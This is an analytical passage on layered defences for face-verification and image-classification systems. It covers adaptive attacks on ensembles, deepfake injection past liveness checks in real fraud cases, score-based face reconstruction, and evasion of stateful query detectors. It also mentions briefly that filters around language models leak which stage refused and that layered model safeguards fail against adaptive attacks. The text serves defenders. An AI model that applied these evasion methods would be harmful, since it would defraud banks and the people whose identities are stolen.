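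Even complete success would not stop an attacker who has all the members. The attacker wants to raise the members' classification losses. Suppose the gradients of $N$ members' losses have length 1 and are all at right angles. A small step along one gradient leaves the other members' losses unchanged, so examples made for one member no longer transfer. But a step along the sum of the gradients raises every member's loss, at $1/\sqrt N$ of the rate of a direct attack on one. Fooling all nine members of such an ensemble would take a change about three times as large as fooling one, and fooling a majority of five, which is three members, would take one about 1.7 times as large.

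The specialist networks of He and colleagues did worse than this estimate, although nobody had trained them to have different gradients. For any given digit, 11 of the networks could vote. If their gradients were unrelated, the attack would need a change 3.3 times as large, but it needed one only 1.8 times as large.

*ATHENA* (2020) trains each weak defence on pictures transformed in a different way. It argues that two or three such defences can't handle every attack but a large and varied collection can. The results of He et al. don't rule this out, since their combinations were small or had members that were trained similarly. However, a larger collection helps against an informed attacker only if its members have different weaknesses.

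### Members that check different facts

Designers can also have the ensemble members check different facts. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) does this for road signs. Its main model identifies the sign, while weaker models recognise the sign's shape and contents. Logical rules connect their answers. For example, a stop sign must be an octagon, so the answer "stop sign" is suspect if the shape model finds a different shape.

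The rules work in two directions. If a sign is a stop sign, it must have certain features, and a missing feature counts against that answer. Other features are enough on their own to identify the sign, and finding one counts in favour. For a yes-or-no decision $o$, and leaving out a constant, the system calculates

$$P(o)\propto\exp\Big(w_*\mathbb 1[o=s_*]+\sum_i w_i\mathbb 1[s_i\Rightarrow o]+\sum_j w_j\mathbb 1[o\Rightarrow s_j]\Big).$$

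Here $s_*$ is the main model's answer, each $s_i$ indicates a sufficient feature, and each $s_j$ indicates a necessary one. $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The system learns the weights $w$ from examples.

Suppose an attacker alters a rectangular speed limit sign so that the main model, with weight 2, classifies it as a stop sign. The shape model, with weight 3, detects no octagon. "Stop sign" then scores 2 and "not a stop sign" scores 3, so the probability of a stop sign is 27%. If the attacker also fools the shape model, the scores become 5 and 3 and the probability rises to 88%.

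Gürel and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding such models improves on the main model's accuracy, averaged over clean and altered pictures. They report large gains in experiments with full and limited attacker access, against both stickers on real signs and small pixel changes. Accuracy on clean signs stayed similar or improved. The proof assumes that the models make independent errors, given the true sign and whether the picture is clean or altered. An attacker who optimises against all the models would try to break that assumption.

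The approach still has an advantage over an ensemble of similar models, because checking extra facts restricts what the attacker can do. An attacker who puts stickers on a sign, for example, has to make a rectangle pass for an octagon as well as change what the sign seems to say. A liveness check and a face matcher also check different facts, yet the joint attack on them succeeded more than half the time when the attacker had the liveness model. Giving models different tasks makes them less likely to fail together by chance, but a single input may still fool them all.

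### What recent tests support

Much of the recent evidence concerns transfer. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect altered face pictures. The organisers made the attacks with a substitute matcher, and three of the four kinds of attack in the final test were new to the entrants. The winning detector missed 0.19% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean ones. Another detector missed slightly fewer altered pictures but wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones.

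These are good results against attackers who ignore the detector, but the organisers did not optimise any attack against the entries. Even some fixed attacks were harder to detect. One detector ranked an altered picture as more suspicious than a clean one 98.9% of the time overall, but only 77.3% when the alteration was a grid of black lines.

In a separate part of the contest, entrants had to defend a face matcher against attacks. The winners blurred each picture first, and one kind of impersonation attack succeeded only 6.1% of the time. Carlini and Wagner had tested a simple blur eight years earlier. It stopped 80% of basic adversarial examples, but an attacker who took the blur into account didn't need to change the image any more than without it. So the contest result can't show how well the winning entry would resist such an attacker.

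*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, reports that in earlier work some ensembles resisted transferred attacks better than single models and others did not.

A defence that is claimed to resist attackers who know how it works needs a much harder test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested a single network that works like an ensemble. It receives randomly altered copies of the picture at several resolutions, and several of its layers each give an answer. In the original kind of test, it correctly classified 62% of attacked pictures from CIFAR-10 and 48% from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. An adaptive attack cut these figures to 11% and 14%. Because the random changes and the rule for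 combining answers had masked the gradients, Zhang and colleagues attacked a version that took a plain average of the answers, and the resulting attacks also worked on the real one.

They also checked the original test by running it on a model modified so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The test found one for only 60% of the pictures. Zhang and colleagues' first attack was also flawed, because it made changes larger than the rules allowed. One of the defence's designers found the error. The figures above come from the corrected attack, run on 100 pictures from each set.

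Carlini took part in all four of these re-tests, so they are not independent. But the designers of 12 of the 13 defences in the 2020 study agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other one did not reply. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes the same pattern in language models, where safeguards that held against fixed attacks have repeatedly failed against adaptive ones.

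One kind of ensemble, randomised smoothing, does come with a guarantee against informed attackers. A single model classifies many noisy copies of a picture, often 1,000, and the system combines the answers. Zhang and colleagues list it among the few approaches that have lasted, along with adversarial training and mathematical certification. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers only limited changes to the picture. Running a model 1,000 times per picture would also be expensive for a service that handles billions of files.

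Results for most of the other ensembles and detectors support the more modest claim that they make attacks harder. He and colleagues' three detectors together increased the necessary distortion by 60%, and dropout increased it about fivefold, but in both cases the changes to colour photographs remained invisible. The extra distortion hardly matters to someone uploading a file, though it could matter more to someone in front of a real camera, who has less control over the picture.

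## When every check reads the same camera feed

An attacker who replaces the camera's output in a selfie login may not need to fool each model separately. A convincing video of the victim contains a face, looks live and matches the enrolled photo, so it can pass the face detector, the liveness check and the matcher.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Here, every check depends on the camera feed showing what was in front of the lens.

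A simple model shows why more checks on the same images may not help. Let $c$ be the share of attacks in which the false feed is good enough to pass every check that uses the camera. Let $p_k$ be the share of the other attacks that pass check $k$, and suppose that the checks fail independently on those. The share of attacks that get through is

$$P=c+(1-c)\prod_k p_k .$$

Suppose 5% of attacks fool every check that reads the camera feed ($c$ = 5%), and each of three such checks independently passes 10% of the other attacks. Then 5.1% of all attacks get through. Adding a fourth check of the same quality on the same images lowers that only to 5.01%. If the fourth check instead uses evidence unrelated to the images, it lowers the rate to 1.0%, even if it misses 20% of attacks.

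### Where the false picture enters

In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something fake in front of the camera, which records it accurately. In an injection attack, the attacker inserts fake image data into the feed at some point after the lens.

A liveness check trained only on presentation attacks, like those in CelebA-Spoof, learns to detect the marks left by photographing a print or screen. An injected picture may have none of these marks. Software that generates faces can leave other traces, but the check may not detect them unless its developers trained it to.

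Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, warns that passing a test against presentation attacks does not establish protection against injection attacks, or vice versa. Haider works for a company that sells identity checks, but the point follows from the fact that the false picture enters the system at a different place in each attack. Laboratories also have separate standards for the two, ISO/IEC 30107-3 for presentation attacks and CEN/TS 18099 for injection attacks.

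### What a blink or a head turn proves

The Dutch central bank, DNB, explains that blinking or smiling for the camera counters the use of photos. A recording of the victim can also show these movements, so some systems ask for movements that the user can't predict. If a system chooses three movements at random from four possibilities, allowing repeats, a video made in advance has a 1 in 64 chance of showing the right sequence.

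That protection works only if the attacker made the video before seeing the requests. If the video is generated live, an attacker can turn his own head when asked, and the video shows another person's face making the same turn. He then gets the sequence right about as often as a genuine customer. The movement still proves that somebody responded to the request, but not that the face in the video belongs to that person.

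Suppose 95% of genuine customers pass a head-turn check, and 2% of attackers with a photo also pass. Passing then multiplies the odds that the user is genuine by 47.5. If the attackers use live-generated video instead and 90% of them pass, passing multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

### The Shanghai invoice fraud

Criminals were already using video made in advance to pass checks that ask for specific movements. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes a 2021 case in which Shanghai prosecutors said a group had deceived a government tax platform's identity check. The group bought personal information and high-definition photographs, and turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. This let a shell company issue false tax invoices with a total face value of 500 million yuan (about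 $76 million), which is not the same as the amount stolen.

An unnamed suspect told a state newspaper that the phone's camera never started and the platform received the finished video instead. "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera," the suspect said. If that account is accurate, this was an injection attack, and the video already contained each movement the platform checked for.

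Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that the prosecutors later said two people had received jail sentences and fines of up to 70,000 yuan. The convictions and the value of the invoices come from an official account, while the detail about the camera comes from one suspect's statement. Neither article gives the number of failed attempts, so the case can't show how reliable the method was.

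### The accounts at ABN AMRO

An online bank has no enrolled face for a new applicant, so it often compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document, and the applicant supplies both pictures.

A man in Amsterdam exploited this at ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank. His trial in March 2026 concerned 46 accounts in other people's names, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The court convicted him in June and put the number at 47, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*. He received 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and has to pay the bank more than €13,000. He or other criminals used the accounts to withdraw cash and to swindle people by posing as bank staff.

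The court found that some of the selfies combined his face with the face on the document. In other applications, he altered the document, using either another photo of the victim or a combination of the two faces. A matcher can correctly find that an altered selfie resembles an altered document photo, but that resemblance is not evidence of who is applying.

Many passports have a chip that holds a digitally signed copy of the photo. A bank that reads the chip gets a reference picture that the applicant can't alter without breaking the signature. However, some customers have no such passport, or no phone that can read the chip.

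The man told the court that somebody else had controlled his computer remotely and generated the images, while he believed he was helping to make AI videos for TikTok. Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie* reports that in March the court postponed its verdict and ordered an investigation of how and when the files had reached his phone. In its final judgment, the court noted that the face shape, hair and beard in the pictures matched his, and that the backgrounds showed places in three countries where he had stayed.

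It is less clear how the pictures reached the bank. Prosecutors described "injected" biometric data and false video clips, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. But *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an article by the security training company Brightside, points out that public reports do not settle whether the man uploaded the selfies or replaced a camera feed. The passages of the judgment that Security.NL quotes don't mention a liveness check. The case is therefore only weak evidence about liveness checks, though it is strong evidence against relying on two pictures from the same applicant.

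Brightside also describes a similar group in Hong Kong, where police arrested eight people in April 2025. The group had used 21 stolen identity cards in 44 bank account applications, about 30 of which succeeded. That would be a success rate of about 68%, although the figure comes from a secondary account and covers only one group that the police caught.

*Unmasking Cybercrime* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes how criminals prepare stolen or AI-generated documents, create a face that matches them, and feed the resulting video into the live check. The document check, the face matcher and the liveness check then all examine material from one attacker, who can make it consistent.

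### The Google enrolment test

In July 2026, Google introduced a way to sign in with a selfie video. *Introducing selfie for sign-in* (Gronberg and Forszt, 2026) presents it as an option for people who are locked out or don't have their usual phone or computer. Users set it up in advance by recording their face while following guided head movements. The feature adds to existing options such as passkeys and recovery contacts (Biometric Update, *Google adds selfie biometrics, liveness for account recovery*).

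Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, tested Google's selfie video sign-in in August. Khambholia's *Red-teaming Google’s new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough* reports that a live person completed Google's liveness test with a synthetic face. The operator made the requested movements while software showed another person's appearance, according to ID Tech's *Reality Defender Enrolls Synthetic Face in Google Selfie Sign-In Test*. The team used commercially available software, and both of its attempts succeeded.

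Two attempts are too few to estimate the true success rate well. If it were only 22%, both attempts would still succeed about 5% of the time. The company also used only one kind of computer and one browser, so the result may not apply to other devices.

The testers enrolled the face in an account that their company owned. Enrolment creates the reference video, so they did not have to match a video that a real user had stored. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection* reports that they did not take over anyone's account or defeat every risk signal Google uses, and that banks don't rely on this feature for customer identity checks. Reality Defender profits from concern about deepfakes and published the result itself. Even so, the two successes show that guided movements did not always keep out a face generated live.

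### Richer evidence from the camera

A depth sensor measures the distance to each part of the face, which an ordinary colour picture doesn't record. An infrared camera records how skin and other materials reflect light that people can't see. Both make it harder to use a flat photo or screen, and Apple's Face ID uses both. But a well-fitted mask also has depth, and an attacker who can replace the colour picture might replace the depth data as well, unless the device protects that path too. The main drawback is the extra hardware, because an ordinary webcam has neither sensor and a bank that required them would exclude many customers.

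A check that uses unpredictable light, such as the coloured sequence in AWS's liveness service, needs only a screen and a camera. A real face close to the screen should reflect the colours at the right moments, in a way that depends on the face's shape and material. An injected recording would have the wrong colours, and live-generated video would have to imitate the reflections as well as the movement. That makes an attack harder, but software could in principle calculate the reflections. Bright rooms weaken the signal, the check takes extra time, and flashing colours are unsuitable for some people with epilepsy.

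Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Professor Ma Lizhuang's research team breaks 18 world records* reports 99.8% accuracy for a method that uses the light reflected from a face to tell live people from pictures, videos and masks. However, the university was promoting its own work. Those fakes are also all shown to a camera, so the figure doesn't establish that the method resists injected video.

Systems can also check whether the face stays consistent from one frame to the next. A generated face may flicker, change shape at certain angles or lag behind the head, and a single photo can't show these signs. But the frames all come from the same feed, so hundreds of them are much less informative than hundreds of separate tests. A steady generated face may pass in every frame. Longer videos also take more time to send and analyse, and a poor connection can make a genuine customer's face look unstable.

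### Detection trials in Hong Kong

Some banks add a model to detect generated faces. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking regulator, included such systems in a programme that lets banks test AI under supervision, with trials due to begin in early 2026 (HKMA, 2025). By October, 20 banks and 14 technology companies had tested 27 uses of AI, most of them unrelated to faces, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*.

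Ping An Digital Bank (2026) reported a detection accuracy of "over 96%" for a system that checks customers' selfies as they arrive. *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) reported that none of about 20 attempts passed in HSBC's trial. Another system for catching identity fraud shortened account opening by about 40%. That is a benefit, since extra checks often slow customers down, but it doesn't measure how many frauds the system stopped.

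Detectors with the same 96% accuracy can miss different shares of fakes. If half of the test pictures were fake, one detector might miss 8% of the fakes and reject no genuine faces, while another might misclassify 4% of each. Ping An's announcement does not give the two error rates separately. A system that let through 14% of attacks on average would still match HSBC's result, stopping 20 out of 20, about 5% of the time.

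A detector's usefulness also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose it correctly classifies 96% of fakes and 96% of genuine customers, and one application in 1,000 is fake. Out of 100,000 applications, it flags 96 of the 100 fakes and 3,996 genuine customers. Only 2.3% of the flagged applications are fraudulent, so refusing them all would turn away about 42 genuine customers for each fraudster.

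Ping An's supplier, OneConnect, had earlier advertised a higher figure. Fintech News Hong Kong credits OneConnect's system with a 99% success rate against deepfakes and says it combines more than 25 modules, including face recognition, document checks and device assessment. The 99% and 96% figures may come from different tests and different combinations of checks, so the difference doesn't show that the system got worse. Neither figure shows how much the evidence from outside the picture contributed.

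### Proof that a real camera took the picture

A bank can also ask for proof of where the images came from. In one version of this check, the phone keeps a secret key in protected hardware. The bank's server sends a fresh random number, and the phone returns the images with a digital signature over both. A valid signature shows that a registered device sent those images after the request. If the protection also covers the path from the camera to the signature, an attacker can't substitute other images along the way.

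This evidence doesn't depend on how realistic the face is, so a better deepfake does not help an attacker defeat it. It does not rule out a presentation attack, because a genuine camera will also sign a real picture of a mask. But the attacker then has to put a fake in front of a lens, where it may show the signs that liveness checks are trained to detect.

Requiring strong proof from the device mostly burdens people with unsuitable equipment. Haider notes that a phone app can usually check more about its device than a web page can. Banks that require such proof may have to turn away customers who use a browser or an older phone, or send them to a branch.

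Even a genuine camera in an unmodified phone can produce a false picture. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) disturbed a phone's camera with radio interference while it recorded faces, which added faint coloured lines to the picture. They tested seven matchers on pictures of 50 people. The table shows how often each matcher failed to match two frames of the same person, at a threshold that admitted 0.1% of ordinary impostors.

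| Matcher | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| Two large face matchers | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet | 5.2–6.1% | 7.6–8.4% |
| VeriLook, a commercial product | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3, a general-purpose image model | 0.7% | 100% |

The 100% figure that Fitzsimmons and Czajka highlight applies to only one matcher, built on a model that was not trained specifically for faces. They suggest that the two unaffected matchers resisted because of how their developers trained them. GhostFaceNet was trained with the same method but did worse, which they attribute to its much smaller size. With seven matchers that also differ in design and training data, the study can't separate these explanations.

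Checking extra frames may not help. When VeriLook failed on a person, it failed on every frame of that person's video, so a vote over the frames would not have corrected its errors.

These tests were quite different from a real login. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used one phone model, showed the faces on a laptop screen and did not test a liveness check. They also compared frames within the same video, whereas a login compares a new picture with a clean enrolled one. The rates therefore measure how much the interference disturbed the matchers, but only roughly indicate how many customers it might lock out.

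The study is weaker evidence that the attack enables impersonation. At a threshold that admitted 5% of ordinary impostors, up to 96% of the distorted faces matched somebody else's. But at that threshold, an undistorted face would match at least one of the 49 other people in the set 92% of the time, assuming independent comparisons. The attack also did not target a chosen victim. It is a more plausible way to make a system reject a genuine user or miss a face than to log in as a particular person.

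A bank can use a device signature to check that images came from a real camera, but the images can still differ from the scene if something disturbed the sensor before the phone signed them.

### Evidence from outside the picture

An injection attack can leave traces in the device or the connection that even a perfect fake face doesn't hide. In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, listed warning signs of deepfake fraud. Haider cites two of them, a customer using a third-party webcam plugin during a live check and a location or device that doesn't fit the customer's identity document.

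These signals are easy to collect, but honest customers also trigger them when they travel, use work computers or install camera software for video meetings. FinCEN cautions that a single warning sign is not proof of wrongdoing. The signals also aren't fully independent of the feed if an attacker controls the device that reports them. Information that the bank's server records directly, or already holds from earlier visits, is harder to falsify than information the device reports. Collecting more of it also intrudes further on customers' privacy.

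A second channel can provide stronger evidence. The bank might call a phone number that it verified through another source, ask for a new capture on a different device, or invite the applicant to a branch. For a new account, a code sent to a number on the application form is much weaker evidence, because the attacker may have supplied that number along with the face. Google has an advantage when it helps an existing user, who may have set up a passkey or a recovery contact before the problem arose. A second channel adds delay, however, and a person who has lost a phone may have lost that channel too.

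Human reviewers are poor deepfake detectors. At the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2026, Reality Defender asked hundreds of security professionals to tell real voices, faces and videos from synthetic ones. Khambholia reports that they scored below 50% on average, no better than guessing, even though they knew that half of the items were fake. The company selected the material and sells an automated alternative, so the score may not reflect how well people detect the fakes that banks usually receive, but it is a good reason not to rely on a human reviewer as the final check.

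People can still notice contradictions that a pipeline misses. ABN AMRO's investigation began with an account whose passport showed a woman and whose selfie showed a man. It is much easier to judge whether those two pictures fit together than whether one of them is synthetic. Haider recommends giving reviewers a short script for checking whether the system flagged the device or camera, whether the applicant's details are consistent, and whether the case needs a second step. With a detector like the one in the earlier example, reviewers would have to check about 4,100 of every 100,000 applications, so the cost of review depends largely on the quality of the automated flags.

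A bank could also compare each new face with those of its other customers. The ABN AMRO accounts were in different names, but their pictures shared the fraudster's hair, beard and face shape, so this search might have linked them sooner. But at a false match rate of one in 10,000, comparing one applicant with a million customers produces about 100 false matches. The bank would need a much stricter threshold or other evidence, such as a shared device, to make the results usable.

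### Limits on new accounts

If all of these checks fail, the bank can still limit the damage. Haider suggests low limits on new accounts and another check before the first large withdrawal or transfer. The limits give the bank time to gather evidence about who opened the account. It may notice payments that look like fraud, or receive a complaint from the person whose name is on the account, before much money has moved.

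Limits apply to each account, so they protect less when an attacker can open many accounts. With a limit of €1,000, the bank and its customers could lose up to €1,000 through one false account and up to €47,000 through 47. Limits also inconvenience honest customers, who may need to pay rent or receive a salary on the first day. A bank can reduce that burden by raising the limit as soon as the customer completes a check that doesn't use the camera.

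## What a refusal tells an attacker, and limits on attempts

An attacker who can't see inside a pipeline can still learn from its answers. If a login shows "no face found", the attacker knows the face detector refused the picture and can work on getting past that detector alone. Security therefore depends partly on what each refusal reveals and how many attempts the system allows.

### Which stage refused

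Suppose a fake has three features, each of which matters to only one stage. The attacker has 20 options for each feature, and one of them works. If the system gives the same answer to every failure, the attacker has to search 8,000 combinations, which takes about 4,000 tries on average. If the system names the stage that refused, the attacker can find the right option for one feature at a time, which takes about 30 tries on average and at most 58. The attacker saves fewer tries in a real selfie login, where a change that helps with one stage can hurt with another.

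The response time can reveal as much as a refusal message. When models run in series and any of them can reject a picture, one that fails at the detector never reaches the later models, so a fast refusal points to an early stage. A system can hide this by making every refusal take the same time, but honest users who are refused may then wait longer.

An attacker can learn something about an email filter from whether it delivers or blocks a file. Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail's router was the public version of Magika, tested this by sending several samples through Gmail, and found similar behaviour. Filters around language models can also reveal which stage refused.

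### What a score gives away

A similarity score shows an attacker whether a change helped, even when the system still refuses. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019) describes how an attacker could collect these scores from failed face logins and use them to reconstruct the victim's face. *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024), a survey, notes that commercial systems don't always release scores. It also describes a step-by-step search that works with coarse scores, so rounding them may not be enough to prevent an attack.

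*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Amazon's face comparison service that needed only 100 scores per person. Each score shows roughly how close the enrolled face is to a face the attacker chose, much as distances from several towns narrow down a place on a map. Different matchers arrange faces in similar ways, so the attacker can estimate where the victim's face lies in a substitute matcher and generate a face to fit that position.

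The service accepted 92.8% of the generated faces from one standard dataset at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. When Kim and colleagues repeated an earlier attack with the same number of scores, it succeeded 0.33% of the time. The generated faces did not look like the victims to a human. The researchers submitted image files directly, so the result doesn't show that these faces would pass a liveness check.

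The simplest defence is to hide the score, although Kim and colleagues point out that insiders may still see it. They also tested a matcher that arranges faces differently from public ones. The attack succeeded against it 0.13% of the time at a threshold meant to admit one ordinary impostor in a million, compared with 33–89% against three other open-source matchers. The attacker used the same substitute throughout, so a better-suited one might succeed more often.

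### When the system says only yes or no

A bare yes or no slows the search without ending it. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, studied an attacker who submits embeddings directly and wants to recover the enrolled one. The accepted embeddings form a region around it, and enough points on the edge of the region reveal the centre. For a matcher that uses cosine similarity, the average number of tries is

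$$\frac{1}{\text{FMR}}+Pd .$$

The first term is the number of tries needed to find one accepted embedding, where FMR is the false match rate. $P$ is the number of tries spent locating each edge point, and $d$ is the length of the embedding. With an FMR of 0.1%, $P=20$ and $d=512$, the attack takes 11,240 tries. In tests of this method, at least 97.6% of the recovered embeddings were almost exact.

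Rahimi and colleagues reduced the number by adding a model that generates realistic faces, which limits the search to embeddings that a real face would produce. The last column below shows how long each search would take at five tries a day.

| What the system returns | Tries needed | Time at five tries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | About 50 | 10 days |
| Yes or no, with the face generator | About 2,000 | 400 days |
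| Yes or no, without it | More than 10,000 | More than 5 years |

An ordinary app user can't submit embeddings, so these figures apply to an attacker who controls the sensor or the software behind it. They still show how much a score helps an attacker and why one accepted input is useful. A yes-or-no answer carries the most information, one bit, when both outcomes are equally likely. If 99% of tries fail, an answer carries only 0.08 bits on average. An attacker with an accepted input can test variations of it near the boundary between acceptance and refusal, where each answer carries much more information.

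### What honest users need to know

A customer in a dark room who reads only "verification failed" may repeat the same mistake until the system blocks further attempts. NIST requires services to help users choose a strong password, particularly after rejecting a weak one.

A face login can help users without revealing why it refused them. It can advise everyone about lighting and position while the camera is running, then return the same refusal whether the liveness check or the matcher rejected the attempt. The advice reveals what the detector finds, but an attacker can often learn that from a public detector. However, a customer whose appearance has changed won't know that the matcher is the problem. Support staff could see the reason in a log and offer another way to prove identity, but this takes time, and an attacker could deceive the staff.

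### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If an attacker has a 5% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is 14.3% in three tries and 40.1% in ten. Reporting only the single-try rate can therefore greatly understate the risk.

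Real tries are rarely independent. If 5% of attackers have a fake that always works and the others have one that never does, the chance of success is still 5% after ten tries. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. If feedback raises the chance of success from 5% on the first try to 10% on the second and 15% on the third, the chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is 27.3%. If the system locks an attacker out after three independent tries at 5% each, the chance stays at 14.3% instead of reaching 40.1% by the tenth try, and the attacker learns nothing more from the system.

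Lockouts also affect customers. Suppose a login wrongly rejects 5% of genuine attempts and locks after three failures in a row. If the errors are independent, three attempts in a row will fail for one customer in 8,000. If the errors come from dark rooms and customers don't turn on a light, the figure could be close to one in 20. Refusals that don't explain the problem therefore make lockouts more common. An attacker can also lock a customer out by failing on purpose.

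NIST requires services to limit the rate of failed attempts. Growing delays can do this with less harm than a permanent lockout. Suppose a system allows three tries without delay, imposes a 30-second wait before the fourth and doubles the wait before each later try. A customer who succeeds on the fourth try waits half a minute. An attacker reaches the tenth try after about an hour and the twentieth after more than six weeks.

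### Work factor

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of work factor, which is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Evtimov and colleagues apply it to machine learning because perfect security is usually impossible. They want defences that are easy to add but hard to overcome.

They found in their own attacks that adversaries "seldom succeed on their first attempt", even with thorough knowledge of the software and the model's parameters. If that is typical, a system that stops answering after several wrong inputs can hinder even a well-informed attacker. They give no success rates, however, so a designer can't use the observation to decide how many tries to allow.

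### Detecting a search in progress

Many services let anyone submit pictures, so they can't simply count failed logins. They can instead look for many slightly different versions of one picture, because most attacks guided by a service's answers involve submitting these.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector that stores a compact description of each picture an account submits. It flags a new picture if its average distance from the 50 most similar stored ones falls below a threshold, which they set to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but triggered averages of 288 and 6,377 detections. If every detection closes an account, the attacker needs about that many accounts.

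Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by disguising the similarity between pictures. Their best attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. They suggest delaying each ban so the attacker can't tell which picture caused it.

The number of accounts an attacker needs matters less if accounts are easy to get. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker has many, so its detector compares each picture with recent ones from all users. It detected most of the tested attacks within two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. When it refused every picture it flagged, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying.

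A detector's refusals also give the attacker feedback. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used refusals to learn how different the pictures had to be to avoid refusal. Their attacks succeeded almost every time against four detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. Earlier attacks had almost never succeeded against the best of the four. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) evaded Blacklight every time, while Blacklight caught rival attacks 95–100% of the time.

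Similarity is also an unreliable sign of an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless pictures can be unexpectedly alike, which causes false alarms. Stills from a security camera are one example. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore also examine how the model's answers change over time. Unlike a security camera, an attacker chooses the next picture in response to earlier answers.

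Their detector found all the attacks in mixed traffic with a false positive rate of at most 6%, while an earlier detector found 97% with a false positive rate of 42%. Their detector also resisted the method of Feng and colleagues, but that method was designed for detectors that compare pictures, so an attack aimed at the pattern in the answers would be a harder test. A 6% false positive rate would be too high for automatic bans on a busy service.

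Evading detection can still make an attack less effective. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) concerns attackers who copy a language model by collecting its answers. When their queries made up 5% of the traffic, choosing less suspicious ones lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. When their queries made up 10% or more, the detector caught them every time.

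Near-duplicate detection works poorly for a face login, because a genuine customer keeps submitting similar pictures of one face. It might also miss the attack by Kim and colleagues, which uses 100 faces chosen to be unlike one another. Counting failures would work better in both cases, since 100 failed comparisons with one enrolled face are easy to notice.

### Why refused queries cost more

Researchers usually measure an attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this misses the main cost of attacking a security system. A social media user can upload hundreds of harmless photos without trouble, but a few prohibited ones can get the account suspended. They write the cost as

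$$C=c_0Q+c_rR,$$

where $Q$ is the total number of queries, $R$ is the number refused, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query, and $c_r$ is the extra cost of a refusal. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that $c_r$ is 1,000 to 10,000 times $c_0$.

Researchers tested existing attacks and found that 50–84% of the queries were of the kind a filter would refuse. They redesigned some of these attacks to make fewer such queries, and tried one on a commercial filter for sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, and the filter flagged 172 of them. The new version needed 311, and the filter flagged 79. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, the original attack takes about 25 accounts and the new version about 12.

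The new version is better whenever $c_r$ exceeds $0.92c_0$, so the choice here is easy. In another family of attacks, the version with the fewest refusals reduced them by only 32–45% and needed hundreds of times as many queries overall. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes how to plan an attack for any ratio of $c_r$ to $c_0$.

A service therefore needs separate limits on refusals and on total queries. In the commercial test, a cap of 250 queries would have stopped the new attack but allowed the original, while a cap of 100 refusals would have done the reverse.

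### What limits cannot stop

Limits apply only to attempts that reach the system. An attacker with a substitute model can test inputs offline without triggering a refusal. The attack on Gmail's router, for example, relied on a public copy of it. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* makes a similar point about passwords, which must be considerably longer to resist offline guessing than to resist guessing through a login that limits tries.

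Debenedetti and colleagues note that such transfer attacks succeed less often than attacks that query the target. Even so, more than a quarter of the pictures in the joint attack on an unseen liveness check and face matcher passed both, and a lockout after one failure would not have stopped those pictures.

An attacker can also spread attempts across many accounts. Suppose a login has a false match rate of one in 10,000, the maximum NIST allows, and permits three tries per account. An attacker who makes three independent tries at each of 100,000 accounts can expect to get into about 30 without exceeding the limit on any of them. Limits per device or network address make this harder, but an attacker can use many devices and addresses too. When criminals apply for new accounts, there may be no account to lock, and each stolen identity can look like a new customer making a first attempt.

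If a fake passes on its first try, as in Reality Defender's test of Google's selfie enrolment, the attacker never reaches the limit.

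## Layered content filters around language models

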